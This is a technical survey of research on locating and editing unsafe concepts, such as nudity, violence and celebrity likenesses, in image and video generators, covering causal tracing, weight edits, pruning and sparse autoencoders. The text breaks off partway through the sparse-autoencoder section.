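# Locating and editing unsafe concepts in image and video generators

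## How image and video generators work and where unsafe content can be stopped

A text-to-image generator turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture, and a video generator turns one into a short clip. Developers train these systems on captioned images from the web, which include pornography, gore and photographs of real people. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) describes the case that most later research builds on, Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter). Stable Diffusion learned from 2.32 billion English image-caption pairs, and its developers kept the pictures that the dataset's creators had marked as potentially inappropriate. The trained model can produce such material on request, and it also does so unasked. When Schramowski and colleagues prompted it with a nationality and the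 word "body", an average of 35% of the pictures across 50 countries showed explicit nudity, and for Japan more than 75% did.

Concept erasure is an attempt to repair this after training by changing the generator, or its computation at run time, so that it no longer depicts a given concept. In this field, a concept is anything a generator can depict on request, such as nudity, a wound, an art style or a named person's face. The most ambitious version first finds the internal parts that carry the concept and then edits only those, which requires some knowledge of what the parts do.

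### From a prompt to a picture

A text encoder, the first network in the generator, splits a prompt such as "a bear watching a bird" into tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces one vector, a list of numbers, for each token. The rest of the system receives only these vectors.

The generator first produces the picture in compressed form. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) trained one network to compress images into a small grid of numbers, called the latent, and another to turn the grid back into pixels. Stable Diffusion's compressor turns a colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels, which takes 196,608 numbers, into a grid of 32 by 32 cells with four numbers each, or 4,096 in total. Nearly all large image and video generators now work on latents, according to the textbook *Generative Models* (2026).

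Training consists of spoiling latents with noise and teaching a third network, the generative backbone, to undo the damage. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, write the spoiling step in a form that covers most current models:

zₜ = αₜ z₀ + σₜ ε

Here z₀ is the clean latent, ε is a grid of random numbers from a normal distribution, and t marks how far the process has gone towards pure noise. The numbers αₜ and σₜ set the mixture. As t grows, αₜ falls towards zero and σₜ rises towards one. In a standard diffusion model the backbone receives the spoiled latent and has to name the noise, and training minimizes its error:

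Loss = E ‖ε − ε̂(zₜ, t, c)‖²

Here ε̂ is the backbone's prediction, c is the caption's token vectors, and ‖·‖² is the sum of squared differences. E is the average over training pictures with their captions, draws of noise, and values of t.

To draw the bear, the system starts from a grid of pure noise, and a different grid would produce a different bear. The backbone predicts the noise in the grid, and a sampling routine removes a little of that predicted noise. These two steps repeat, often around 50 times, until a clean latent remains for the decoder to expand into an image.

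Most systems also exaggerate the effect of the prompt. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, dropped the conditioning information at random during training, so that one network learned to predict noise both with it and without it. At each step of generation the sampler asks for both predictions and extrapolates from one through the other:

Guided prediction = ε̂(zₜ, t, ∅) + s · [ε̂(zₜ, t, c) − ε̂(zₜ, t, ∅)]

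Here ∅ is the empty prompt and s is the guidance scale. At s = 1 the formula returns the ordinary prediction for the prompt. Larger values give pictures that fit the prompt better but vary less. The difference in the square brackets acts as a direction, in this example towards bears and birds. Several safeguards compute the same kind of direction for an unwanted concept and steer generation away from it.

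### How words reach the picture

In Rombach and colleagues' design the words enter the backbone through cross-attention, an operation that recurs in many of its layers:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

Learned weight matrices turn each location in the half-finished picture into a query, one row of the matrix Q. They also turn each prompt token's vector into a key, a row of K, and a value, a row of V. Multiplying Q by the transpose of K scores each location against each token. Dividing the scores by √d, where d is the number of entries in a key, keeps them in a workable range, and the softmax function turns each location's scores into positive weights that add up to one. The location then receives the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. A location whose query matches the key for "bear" receives mostly the value for "bear". *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross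 Attention Control* (2022) plotted these weights for a picture of a bear and a bird, producing a map for each word of the regions it influences.

In cross-attention, the keys and values depend only on the text. Editing the two matrices that produce them in each layer can therefore change what a word contributes to every future image, without altering the rest of the network. This made cross-attention an early target for concept erasure.

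### Model families, and what video adds

The early Stable Diffusion models use a U-Net as their backbone, which shrinks the grid through successive layers and expands it again, mostly with local filters. In *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*, Peebles and Xie (2022) replaced the U-Net with a transformer, the architecture behind language models. Their diffusion transformer cuts the latent into square patches, treats each patch as a token and passes the sequence through a stack of similar blocks.

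Flow matching changes the training target and can run on either kind of backbone. In its common straight-line form, αₜ is 1 − t and σₜ is t, so the clean latent and the noise lie at the two ends of a line, and the backbone predicts the velocity along it, ε − z₀, instead of the noise. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024) presents Stable Diffusion 3, which uses flow matching and also has no separate cross-attention, a change that matters more for editing. Text and image tokens keep their own weights but join a single attention operation, in which information flows in both directions. The text vectors therefore change as they pass through the backbone, so an edit designed for fixed keys and values needs reworking.

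Autoregressive image models predict a picture piece by piece instead of denoising it. In next-scale models, which *Edit the Bits, Diff the Codes* (2026) traces to a 2024 model called VAR, a transformer first predicts a small, coarse map of the picture and then a series of larger maps of corrections. *Infinity* (2024) writes the probability of a picture as the product p(R₁) · p(R₂ | R₁) · p(R₃ | R₁, R₂) and so on, where each R is one map of corrections. Every factor also depends on the prompt, which enters through cross-attention. An edit that applies only at certain denoising steps would have to apply at certain scales in these models.

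Video adds a time axis. The generator in *Wan* (2025) is a diffusion transformer with flow matching and cross-attention, and its compressor shrinks a clip eightfold in height and width and about fourfold in time. An 81-frame clip at 1280 by 720 pixels becomes 75,600 tokens, compared with 3,600 for a single image of that size. Wan was trained first on still images and then on images and clips together, so it could already depict what it had learned from still images before it learned motion. The movement in a clip can also be violent even when each frame looks harmless.

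Research on erasure has lagged behind these changes. Li and colleagues listed 23 erasure methods, including their own, and the models each one runs on. Twenty run on version 1 of Stable Diffusion, which is a U-Net, and two run on version 3.

### Five places to intervene

A safeguard can act at any of five points along the chain.

1. Training data. Curation removes unsafe images before training starts. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, cite Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose developers screened the data with a classifier, and GLIDE, an early generator by OpenAI, whose developers dropped every image with a person in it.
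2. The text encoder. Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TEA*, retrain only this network, until a prompt for a nude figure yields nearly the same vectors as a matching prompt for a clothed one. The backbone keeps its weights and simply receives different input.
3. The generative backbone. Editors fine-tune it, rewrite some of its weights by formula, or switch off chosen components after localization, the search for the parts that cause a concept to appear.
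4. The sampling process. Schramowski and colleagues leave all weights alone. At every step they ask the network for a third prediction, based on a text that lists unwanted content, and push the picture away from it wherever the prompt would lead there.
5. Filters before or after generation. These are separate classifiers that block a prompt or a finished picture. Stable Diffusion 1.4 comes with one that turns explicit images black.

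The five interact. Stable Diffusion 2.0's backbone was trained on filtered data, but its text encoder was trained on unfiltered data. Schramowski and colleagues still found an association between certain nationalities and nudity in the model, though it was weaker than before, and adding their steering method reduced it further. They nevertheless advise against removing all inappropriate images from training data, because steering a model away from such content requires that the model has learned what it looks like. Advocates of curation would reply that a model that never learned this doesn't need steering.

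### What counts as unsafe

Three kinds of content recur in this research. Explicit content means nudity and sexual acts. Violent content means wounds, blood and people harming one another; Chen and colleagues label horror separately. Identity-specific content is a recognizable likeness of a real person, which may be harmful because of whose face it is and whether that person agreed, even if the picture shows nothing objectionable. *EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) therefore treats likeness as a separate category, concerned with privacy and the unauthorized use of a person's image. Its test covers 50 celebrities whom Stable Diffusion already draws reliably, so the results don't apply to private individuals whose faces a user might add to a model later.

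For the first two kinds, the usual definition covers material that may offend, insult, threaten or cause anxiety when viewed directly. This definition is so broad that nearly every decision about what to block depends on the policy chosen. Schramowski and colleagues point out that an artist and a four-year-old need different settings. The weakest setting of their method can leave nudity in an oil painting while removing it from plainly pornographic images.

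Experiments use a classifier to define what the policy counts as unsafe, often without much discussion. The standard tool for nudity is NudeNet, which detects exposed body parts and gives each a confidence score. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) counts nine of its labels as nudity, including feet, armpits and bellies, with a confidence threshold of 0.6. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) counts only breasts and genitals, with a threshold of 0.45.

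Whether an edit appears to reduce nudity can depend on which body parts are counted. *ScaleErasure* (2026) breaks down NudeNet's detections for a next-scale model by body part. The unedited model's images produced 1,042 detections, 485 of which were armpits. After UCE, an edit that rewrites attention weights by formula, the total fell 38% to 646, but detections of breasts and genitals rose from 314 to 338.

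### How researchers measure success

Most studies take their test prompts from I2P (inappropriate image prompts), which Schramowski and colleagues assembled. They searched a public gallery of Stable Diffusion pictures with 26 keywords for seven categories (hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity) and kept the 4,703 distinct prompts behind the top results. Two image classifiers labeled 39% of the resulting pictures inappropriate, but a toxicity classifier flagged only 1.5% of the prompts, so a blocklist of bad words would miss most of them.

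I2P is an imprecise test for any single concept. When Chen and colleagues had three people label one Stable Diffusion picture per prompt, 15.5% showed nudity and 10.1% showed violence. An edit that did nothing would leave about 84% of the pictures free of nudity, so a low rate after an edit means little without the rate before it. Chen and colleagues also found the original category labels inconsistent and redid them.

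The detectors also make mistakes. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) checked a nudity detector by hand on 1,800 detected items, from pictures chosen for clear cues, and found both missed nudity and false alarms. In *VisualErase* (2026), NudeNet flagged 36 of 118 pictures that an attack had produced from an edited model, while a stricter check for recognizable anatomy found none. The stricter check makes the paper's own method look better, but a gap that wide makes any rate from NudeNet alone hard to trust. Schramowski and colleagues estimate that Q16, a broader classifier that many studies use for violence, has a false-alarm rate of roughly 9%. Q16 and NudeNet together still flagged that same share of pictures under the strongest setting Schramowski and colleagues tested, so the true share may have been close to zero.

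*Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that a low flag rate does not mean the picture still shows the requested scene. Farashah and colleagues found that some methods for erasing celebrities scored well partly by producing images with no face.

The recovery rate, which many papers call attack success rate, is the share of attempts in which an erased concept reappears. Researchers usually measure it with adversarial prompts, which are written or optimized to get around a safeguard. Li and colleagues warn that a high rate can come from images that merely fool the detector, and they also require the output to match the prompt. A low rate applies only to the attacks that were tried, and it should be compared with the rate for the unedited model. On three adversarial prompt sets, Farashah and colleagues measured an average rate of 92.6%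 for unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 but 42.8% for unedited version 3.5. Their edit reduced these to 1.1% and 7.5%.

Researchers use two other metrics to estimate collateral loss, the damage an edit does to content it should have left alone. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the statistics of a large set of generated pictures with those of real photographs, and lower is better. The CLIP score uses CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, to rate how well a picture fits its prompt, and higher is better. Both are usually computed over thousands of pictures generated from everyday captions, so damage to one related concept barely changes them. Wei and colleagues found that most of the five methods they tested kept FID near or below the original model's value, yet the edited models drew things resembling the erased concept worse than unrelated things. FID can also overstate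 the damage. At Schramowski and colleagues' strongest setting, it worsened from 14.4 to 18.8, but 64% of users' judgments rated the steered pictures at least as good as the originals.

These measures are loose enough to allow three views of what an edit achieves. The first is that unsafe concepts sit in identifiable parts of a generator, so an editor can find and remove them with little effect on everything else. Xie, Liu and Zhang (2025) write in *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* that erasure methods typically assume concepts can be separated in this way. The second is that edits mostly stop the usual words from producing a concept, and the model can still draw it in response to other prompts or attacks. The third is that protection should come mainly from outside the trained network, by curating the training data and filtering the model's inputs and outputs.

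## The case that unsafe concepts sit in identifiable layers

Fine-tuning a whole generator to erase one concept takes time and can change images unrelated to that concept. According to the first of the three views, most of this effort is unnecessary. If a few layers store the model's information about a concept, an editor can find those layers and change only their weights. Such an edit would take little compute, and the model would still generate everything else as before because the other layers would be unchanged.

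The idea came from research on language models, which had traced factual knowledge to a few neighbouring layers in the middle of the network. Part of its appeal is that experiments can disprove it. If a layer carries a concept, restoring that layer in a damaged model should bring the concept back, and hiding the concept from that layer should make the concept disappear. Editing a different layer should not affect the concept.

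### Causal tracing in Stable Diffusion

Basu, Zhao and colleagues ran the first of these tests on Stable Diffusion in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023). They adapted causal tracing, a method that damages the model's input, restores one internal part at a time and checks which restoration brings the concept back. Tracing the caption "airplane in the style of Van Gogh" takes three kinds of run.

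1. In the clean run, the model draws the caption as usual, and the researchers record the output of every layer.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "Van Gogh" before the text encoder processes them. The picture no longer follows the caption.
3. In the restored run, they keep the damaged input but overwrite the output of one layer with its recording from the clean run, at every denoising step. If the style comes back, that layer counts as a causal state for style.

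They repeated the restored run for each of the U-Net's 70 layers, and then for the layers of the text encoder, where they restored the vector of one token at a time. The CLIP score between picture and caption gave each layer a number:

Indirect effect of a layer = CLIP(restored picture, caption) − CLIP(corrupted picture, caption)

The second term is the same for every layer, so the first is enough to rank them. Faithful and unfaithful pictures had similar CLIP scores, which made it hard to choose a cut-off score for calling a state causal. The researchers therefore had people judge the pictures for ten captions per attribute. They set the cut-off at the lowest average score of any layer that had passed for all ten captions.

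The main test used 168 captions that place an object somewhere ("a photo of a vase in a room"), 560 that name an artist's style, 560 that name a colour and 56 that describe an animal doing something. The team also wrote captions that specify how many objects to draw, but Stable Diffusion draws the wrong number too often for tracing to make sense.

The U-Net result counted against this view. Causal states were spread across many places, most densely in the layers that expand the grid again, and their locations differed by attribute. The first self-attention layer, where parts of the picture exchange information, could restore a style but not an object, a colour or an action. Of the cross-attention layers, where the words enter, one in the middle of the network could restore only actions, and most of the others could not restore anything by themselves. Disabling one causal layer in such a network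 may achieve little, because another layer can still supply the style.

In the text encoder, by contrast, Basu, Zhao and colleagues found a single causal state across all four attributes, the output of the first self-attention layer at the last token of the subject. In the Van Gogh example, that token is the end of the painter's name. Stable Diffusion uses a CLIP text encoder, in which each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so this token is the first whose vector can contain information about the whole name.

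Tracing might have found where the name enters the encoder rather than where the encoder stores information about Van Gogh. The first layer comes right after the damaged input, so restoring it repairs much of what the later layers receive. Editing that layer is a more direct test of whether it stores the information.

### DiffQuickFix, an edit to one matrix

The first self-attention layer ends in a weight matrix that produces its output. DiffQuickFix, the editing method in the same paper, replaces this one matrix. The editor picks pairs of captions, one with the concept and one with a harmless substitute, such as "Van Gogh" and "painting". The new matrix W is the one that minimizes

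Σᵢ ‖W kᵢ − vᵢ‖² + λ ‖W − W′‖²

Here kᵢ is the vector that arrives at the matrix for the last token of "Van Gogh" in pair i, W′ is the old matrix, and vᵢ is the output of the old matrix for "painting". The first term pushes the new matrix to turn the painter's name into whatever the old one produced for the substitute. The second keeps the new matrix close to the old one, so that other words pass through much as before, and the number λ sets the balance between the two. Because the matrix acts linearly, the best W has an exact formula:

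W = (λW′ + Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ)(λI + Σᵢ kᵢkᵢᵀ)⁻¹

I is the identity matrix. The method needs no training pictures or gradual adjustment. It takes about a second per concept, while the fine-tuning methods the team compared it with took about six minutes.

For the concepts the team tested, editing the causal layer made pictures match the erased style or object less well, by about as much as fine-tuning did. The same edit in any of the eleven later self-attention layers did not change the pictures. This result is expected under this view and is some evidence against the alternative explanation above. The method can also replace one piece of knowledge with another. When asked for the president of the United States, one model drew Donald Trump before the edit and Joe Biden after it. The CLIP score for the outdated answer fell from 0.28 to 0.23, and the score for the new one rose from 0.22 to 0.29.

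According to the appendices of *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, one edit can cover many concepts. The team removed the styles of 50 artists together, and the average CLIP score between the pictures and the artists' names fell from 0.29 to 0.21. In a separate test, they removed one concept at a time from a set of ten, which included Monet, Snoopy and cats, and the scores of the pictures for the other nine hardly changed.

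In the first year, results for artists and cartoon characters supported the view that concepts sit in identifiable layers. Editing one matrix in one layer had roughly the effect that supporters of this view would want.

### Newer models and a different test

Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) found that much of this depended on the model. In *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, they repeated the tracing on several other generators, including SDXL, a larger member of the Stable Diffusion family, and DeepFloyd, an open-source model with a different kind of text encoder. Neither SDXL nor DeepFloyd had the single causal state in the text encoder. The table compares these results with those of LocoGen, a second method the team developed in response. The table's last two columns give the first layer of the controlling group.

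| Model | Text encoder | Single causal state in the encoder | Causal layers in the U-Net | LocoGen: style | LocoGen: objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | one CLIP encoder | yes | many | 8 | 6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | one CLIP encoder | yes | many | 8 | 8 |
| SDXL | two CLIP-type encoders | no | about 5% of layers | 45 | 15 |
| DeepFloyd | T5 | no | none strong | varies with the prompt | varies with the prompt |

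Basu, Rezaei and colleagues concluded that a single causal state arises only when a model relies on one CLIP encoder alone. That makes sense for SDXL, where two encoders read the prompt, so repairing one layer in one of them still leaves a damaged name in the other. T5 is a language model's encoder that reads in both directions, so information about a name can spread to the surrounding tokens instead of staying in one.

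LocoGen replaces damage and repair with a test that gives a few of the U-Net's cross-attention layers a different prompt. Normally all these layers receive the same text vectors. In LocoGen, for example, most layers receive "a house in the style of Van Gogh", while a small group of neighbouring layers receives "a painting". If the picture lacks Van Gogh's brushwork, the style must have depended on that group.

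To find the right group, the researchers slide a window of m adjacent layers through the network. At each position they generate pictures from a set of prompts and compute the average CLIP score between the pictures and the original prompts. They choose the position with the lowest score and set m to the smallest window size that brings the score below a threshold. Considering only adjacent layers shortens the search, because SDXL's 70 cross-attention layers allow 68 windows of three adjacent layers but 54,740 sets of any three. However, the search cannot find a concept that depends on layers far apart.

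In SDXL, a window of three layers out of 70 controlled style, and a window of five controlled objects. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, a window of two was enough for either. The paper's layer list for that model counts the key and value matrices separately, so this may be a single cross-attention layer. OpenJourney, a relative of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned on images from the commercial generator Midjourney, had its controlling layers in the same places. The location seems to depend more on the architecture than on the last round of training data, which would help anyone editing many modified copies of one open-weight model. DeepFloyd was the exception, with no general location for style, because the layers controlling Van Gogh's style began at 12 and those controlling Monet's began at 16.

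The two papers tested cross-attention differently, which explains why it hardly mattered in the first and was central in the second. Restoring a layer shows whether that layer is enough to bring a style back, and a single cross-attention layer usually isn't. Swapping the prompt shows whether the style survives when a few layers receive a prompt that doesn't mention it, and it often doesn't. The second test is more relevant to removing a concept.

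The paper reports that the swap succeeded in 92.58% of cases, but this figure includes partial changes. Five people compared 132 pairs of pictures, from before and after the swap, and rated the change from 1 (none) to 5 (complete). Any rating above 1 counted as a success. The share of ratings that were 4 or 5 was only 37.5% for artistic styles, compared with 62.2% for objects and 86.7% for facts such as the identity of the president.

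LocoEdit permanently edits the layers that LocoGen has found. It uses the same kind of formula as DiffQuickFix, but applies it to those layers' key and value matrices. It removed styles and altered objects in the Stable Diffusion models, OpenJourney and SDXL, though style edits had a smaller effect in SDXL and Stable Diffusion 2.1. The edits caused little collateral loss. On 320 everyday prompts, the average CLIP score (multiplied by 100) was 30.04 before editing, 29.99 after a style edit and 29.40 after an object edit. With DiffQuickFix, the scores after style and object edits were 29.61 and 29.32.

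On DeepFloyd the edits produced meaningless pictures. The formula changes how the model handles the last token of the name, which is enough when a CLIP encoder has put the name's information in that token. DeepFloyd's T5 encoder leaves part of the information in other tokens, and Basu, Rezaei and colleagues suspect that editing all of them would destroy too much else. So a researcher can know which layers a concept depends on and still have no good way to edit them.

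### Diffusion transformers

These papers studied U-Nets, but newer generators mostly use transformers. In *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts in the transformers PixArt-α (28 blocks), FLUX (57 blocks) and SANA (10 blocks).

Their method measures how much each word adds to the picture in each block. The contribution of text token j to image token i is the size of the text token's share of the weighted sum that the image token receives through attention:

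cont(i, j) = ‖ Σₕ aʰᵢⱼ vʰⱼ Wʰₒ ‖

Attention runs in several parallel heads, indexed by h. Here aʰᵢⱼ is the attention weight, vʰⱼ is the token's value vector, and Wʰₒ is the matrix that maps the head's output back into the image token. This measure accounts for both the weights and what they multiply, whereas a plain attention map shows only the weights, so a word with a high weight and a tiny value vector scores low here.

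The researchers wrote a dataset of prompts called LOCK, which covers 1,108 artistic styles, 50 safety-related concepts, 40 animals, 31 copyrighted characters, 30 celebrities and 20 famous places. Each concept appears in many prompts, and each prompt is paired with a neutral version. For example, "the Batman walking through a desert" is paired with "a character walking through a desert". For every block, the researchers average the contribution of the concept's tokens over all image tokens, the prompts and several random starts, then rank the blocks by this average.

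A block's high rank shows only that the words add a lot to the picture at that point. To test whether the concept depends on the K highest-ranked blocks, Zarei and colleagues generate the picture again, giving those blocks the neutral version of the prompt and all other blocks the full prompt. In PixArt-α, they swap the input to cross-attention. In FLUX, the text vectors change from block to block, so they run the model on both prompts and overwrite the text vectors in the chosen blocks with those from the neutral run. They then measure whether the concept is still visible, using the CLIP score and a vision-language model that detects whether the concept is present. For styles, they also use a network trained to compare styles.

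Concentration varied a good deal by model. In SANA the same narrow set of blocks repeatedly ranked highest, while in PixArt-α the top-ranked blocks were more scattered. Concentration also varied by category. In FLUX, withholding a copyrighted character from just two of the 57 blocks noticeably lowered the CLIP score, and characters, places and celebrities all faded faster than animals. This difference is not very surprising, since Batman has one name and one costume, while an animal is a broad class with many words and appearances.

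PixArt-α could recognizably reproduce the styles of 156 artists. Withholding the artist's name from two of the model's 28 blocks left 109 styles recognizable, and withholding it from four left 32. For about 80% of the artists, then, the style depended on four blocks or fewer. The researchers ranked the blocks separately for each artist, so the four may differ between artists. Van Gogh's style took about twelve. Flat, simple styles such as Patrick Caulfield's needed fewer blocks than richly textured ones such as Monet's, but the evidence for this pattern is thin, because it comes from giving GPT-4o the groups of artists and asking whether they had anything in common.

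When the researchers tested PixArt-α, ranking blocks by attention was about 28 times faster than trying every window of six neighbouring blocks, but it did not find the best ones. The best window lowered the CLIP score for style by 0.0232, while the six top-ranked blocks lowered it by 0.0194. The ranking also doesn't show how many blocks a concept needs, so someone has to try several values of K and look at the pictures.

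The team found that fine-tuning only five of the model's 28 blocks removed the styles of 30 artists about as well as fine-tuning the whole model.

### Autoregressive models

A next-scale autoregressive model runs every layer again at every scale, so a layer alone doesn't fully specify where a concept sits. In *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) rank combinations of layer, scale and position. A position is one cell of the grid at the current scale or, in a video, one cell in one stretch of time.

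Their method, LoCo, scores every combination with nearly the same measure as Zarei and colleagues used. For layer ℓ, scale s and position p the score is

Score(ℓ, s, p) = ‖ [Σⱼ a¹ⱼ v¹ⱼ ; … ; Σⱼ aᴴⱼ vᴴⱼ] ‖

where j runs over the tokens of the concept, a and v are the attention weights and values at that layer, scale and position, and the semicolons mean that the results from the H heads stand one after another in a long vector. LoCo averages the scores over many prompts, keeps the top 5% of combinations and swaps in a neutral prompt there and nowhere else. The models were Infinity and HunyuanImage-3.0 for pictures and InfinityStar for video, and the prompts came from a new set of 1,467 concepts in ten categories, 65 of them safety-related.

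Intervening on any 5% of a network might damage a concept, so Jiang and colleagues also intervened on the lowest-scoring 5% and on a random 5% as controls. Images from the unedited Infinity model had a CLIP score of 0.284 with the target concept and 0.312 with the rest of the scene.

| Where the neutral prompt goes | Score for the concept | Score for the rest of the scene |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.284 | 0.312 |
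| Lowest-scoring 5% | 0.282 | 0.311 |
| Random 5% | 0.252 | 0.264 |
| Highest-scoring 5% | 0.185 | 0.311 |

The targeted swap removed much of the concept with almost no damage to the scene, while the random swap harmed the scene more than the concept. The researchers also tried every combination of layer and scale. The best region lowered the concept's score by 0.102, barely more than LoCo's 0.099.

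The concept signal that LoCo intercepts is also concentrated early in generation, with 94.7% of it in the first two of the ten scales, when the picture is still a handful of coarse cells. The later scales contribute only small refinements, so an edit that acts late would miss most of the signal.

As with diffusion transformers, the researchers chose the cut-off by looking at results. LoCo provides no way to determine from the model itself whether a concept needs 2% or 10% of the combinations.

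### What researchers have shown for unsafe content

Nearly all the evidence so far concerns painters, cartoon characters, landmarks and household objects. Neither U-Net paper traced nudity or violence, and the action captions in the first describe animals eating and running. The closest either paper comes to identity-specific content is an edit that changes which politician a job title produces. After that edit, the model can still draw both men by name.

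The first real test of the text-encoder result on unsafe content went badly. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* applied DiffQuickFix to nudity. On 931 prompts from I2P, the share of pictures with nudity fell from 24.81% to 7.09%, but the CLIP score on everyday captions also fell, from 0.310 to 0.273. That drop was several times the loss Basu, Rezaei and colleagues measured on their everyday prompts after editing styles and objects. Who ran the test does not fully explain the difference, because DiffQuickFix did well on painting styles in the same paper. There, 96.4% of the prompts for an erased style no longer produced it, and 93.9% of the pictures in other styles remained recognizable.

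The paper's explanation is that nudity is more abstract than a style or an object. A prompt can specify a painter's style by name, but nudity emerges from a combination of cues, such as posture and how much skin is visible, and the words for these cues also occur in harmless prompts. The first layer of the text encoder processes these words more or less separately, and only the later layers combine them into a meaning. A more aggressive edit in the first layer supports this reading. It pushed the vectors for nudity in random directions and cut the rate to 0.75%, but the CLIP score fell sharply to 0.187.

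The paper's own method, HiRM, still adjusts only the first block of the encoder, but trains it until the output of the last block no longer expresses nudity. On the full I2P set, HiRM's better variant reduced the nudity rate from 17.80% to 0.66%, with a CLIP score of 0.306 against 0.315 for the unedited model. DiffQuickFix reduced the rate to 2.02%, with a CLIP score of 0.289. On FLUX, which also reads the prompt through a T5 encoder, DiffQuickFix lowered the rate only from 4.49% to 4.44%, while HiRM lowered it to 3.23%. So the causal state that tracing found was a usable place to make the edit even for nudity, but tracing does not show that the edit's target is better defined elsewhere.

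The evidence on unsafe content in diffusion transformers is thinner than the size of LOCK suggests. Zarei and colleagues applied the same ranking and check to the safety concepts in all three models, and their FLUX examples include a naked woman and a person with blood on their hands. But their text compares only characters, places, celebrities and animals. The safety category also mixes nudity, corpses and beatings, so an average over its 50 concepts could hide large differences between them. The method's best support for locating a kind of potentially unsafe content comes from celebrities, who were among the concepts that faded fastest in FLUX. Like Batman, each celebrity has a distinctive name that the method can trace.

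LoCo provides the strongest evidence that nudity has a stable location in these models, at least when the prompt names it. When Jiang and colleagues repeated the search for nudity with different random starts, the selected combinations overlapped by 87.5% on average (the share of all combinations in either selection that were in both). With different prompts, the overlap was 81.4%. Both figures are only slightly below those for Van Gogh, Batman and the Eiffel Tower. Researchers have also begun to look for such a location in video generators. *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur* (2026) selects a layer before erasing nudity or a celebrity.

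Even when the location was stable, editing there could degrade images for ordinary prompts. Swapping in the neutral prompt at the top 5% of combinations cut the nudity NudeNet detected in Infinity's images by about three quarters, but FID on everyday captions worsened from 29.3 to 52.4. Fine-tuning the model at the same combinations removed somewhat less nudity and kept FID at 29.9. When the researchers chose where to fine-tune by layer alone, instead of by all three dimensions, FID rose to 33.2. Choosing by scale alone raised it to 48.2, and more nudity remained in both cases.

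It remains uncertain how separate the location is from everything else. The combinations for nudity overlapped with those for other concepts by only 5.2%, close to the 2.6% or so expected from two random selections of 5%. But those other concepts were entirely different from nudity. An edit against nudity has to distinguish naked people from clothed ones, and LoCo's map for nudity often shows the outline of a human figure. Jiang and colleagues expect closely related concepts to share some of their routes through the model.

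## The case for editing single neurons and sparse features

If closely related concepts depend on the same layer, editing the whole layer will tend to affect all of them. Some researchers therefore look for smaller parts to edit. A layer consists of neurons, units that each compute one number from many weighted inputs. If only a small share of these neurons or weights help generate nudity, researchers could change those and leave the rest of the layer unchanged, including whatever it contributes to pictures of clothed people.

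A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, so switching it off can damage all of them. An early method edited the generator's weights anyway, after comparing how much each weight mattered with and without the target concept. Many later methods first translate a layer's activity into units that ideally respond to one concept each, then edit those units.

### Pruning the weights a concept relies on

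*ConceptPrune* (Chavhan, Li and Hospedales, 2024) deletes the weights in Stable Diffusion 1.5 that score highly for an unwanted concept. It adapts the score from a method for shrinking language models, in which engineers delete the lowest-scoring weights because the model can do without them.

The search covers the U-Net's 16 feed-forward layers, which process each location in the picture separately. Each layer multiplies a location's vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix, W. To erase Van Gogh's style, the editor changes only W, in four steps.

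1. Generate pictures from pairs of prompts such as "a cat in Van Gogh style" and "a cat", starting both from the same noise.
2. At each denoising step, score every weight twice, once for the Van Gogh prompts and once for the plain ones, with Score(i, j) = |Wᵢⱼ| · ‖Xⱼ‖. Here Xⱼ lists the values of the weight's input across all prompts and locations, so a weight scores highly when it is large and its input is active.
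3. In each row of W, select the weights that rank in the top k% for the Van Gogh prompts and also score higher for those prompts than for the plain ones.
4. Set to zero every weight selected at any of the early steps. Ten of the 50 steps were enough for most concepts.

The comparison in step 3 matters because some weights score highly for a painted cat only because they help to draw cats.

The selected weights made up less than 3% of the matrices searched and about 0.12% of the whole model. Zeroing the weights selected for nudity cut the number of I2P prompts that produced it from 796 to 47, a 94.1% reduction, compared with 85.6% for UCE. After edits to artists' styles, FID on everyday captions worsened from 14.5 to 16.9.

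The edits were less precise among similar concepts. When Chavhan and colleagues erased the English springer, a few related dog breeds disappeared as well. Li and colleagues later measured this effect for painters in Stable Diffusion 1.4. After ConceptPrune erased Van Gogh's style, a classifier failed to detect the styles of five other artists in 39.2% of the pictures that should have shown them, up from 6.2% before the edit. For five everyday objects, the failure rate rose only from 0.7% to 0.9%.

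Pruning also transferred poorly to a newer architecture. Li and colleagues adapted it to Stable Diffusion 3, where it removed nearly all of the target concepts but cut the CLIP score on everyday captions from 25.37 to 15.16.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites a layer's activity as a few active features out of many. A feature is a unit of this auxiliary network, as distinct from a neuron of the generator, and ideally stands for one concept. In its standard form the network has an encoder and a decoder:

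z = ReLU(W_enc (x − b) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b

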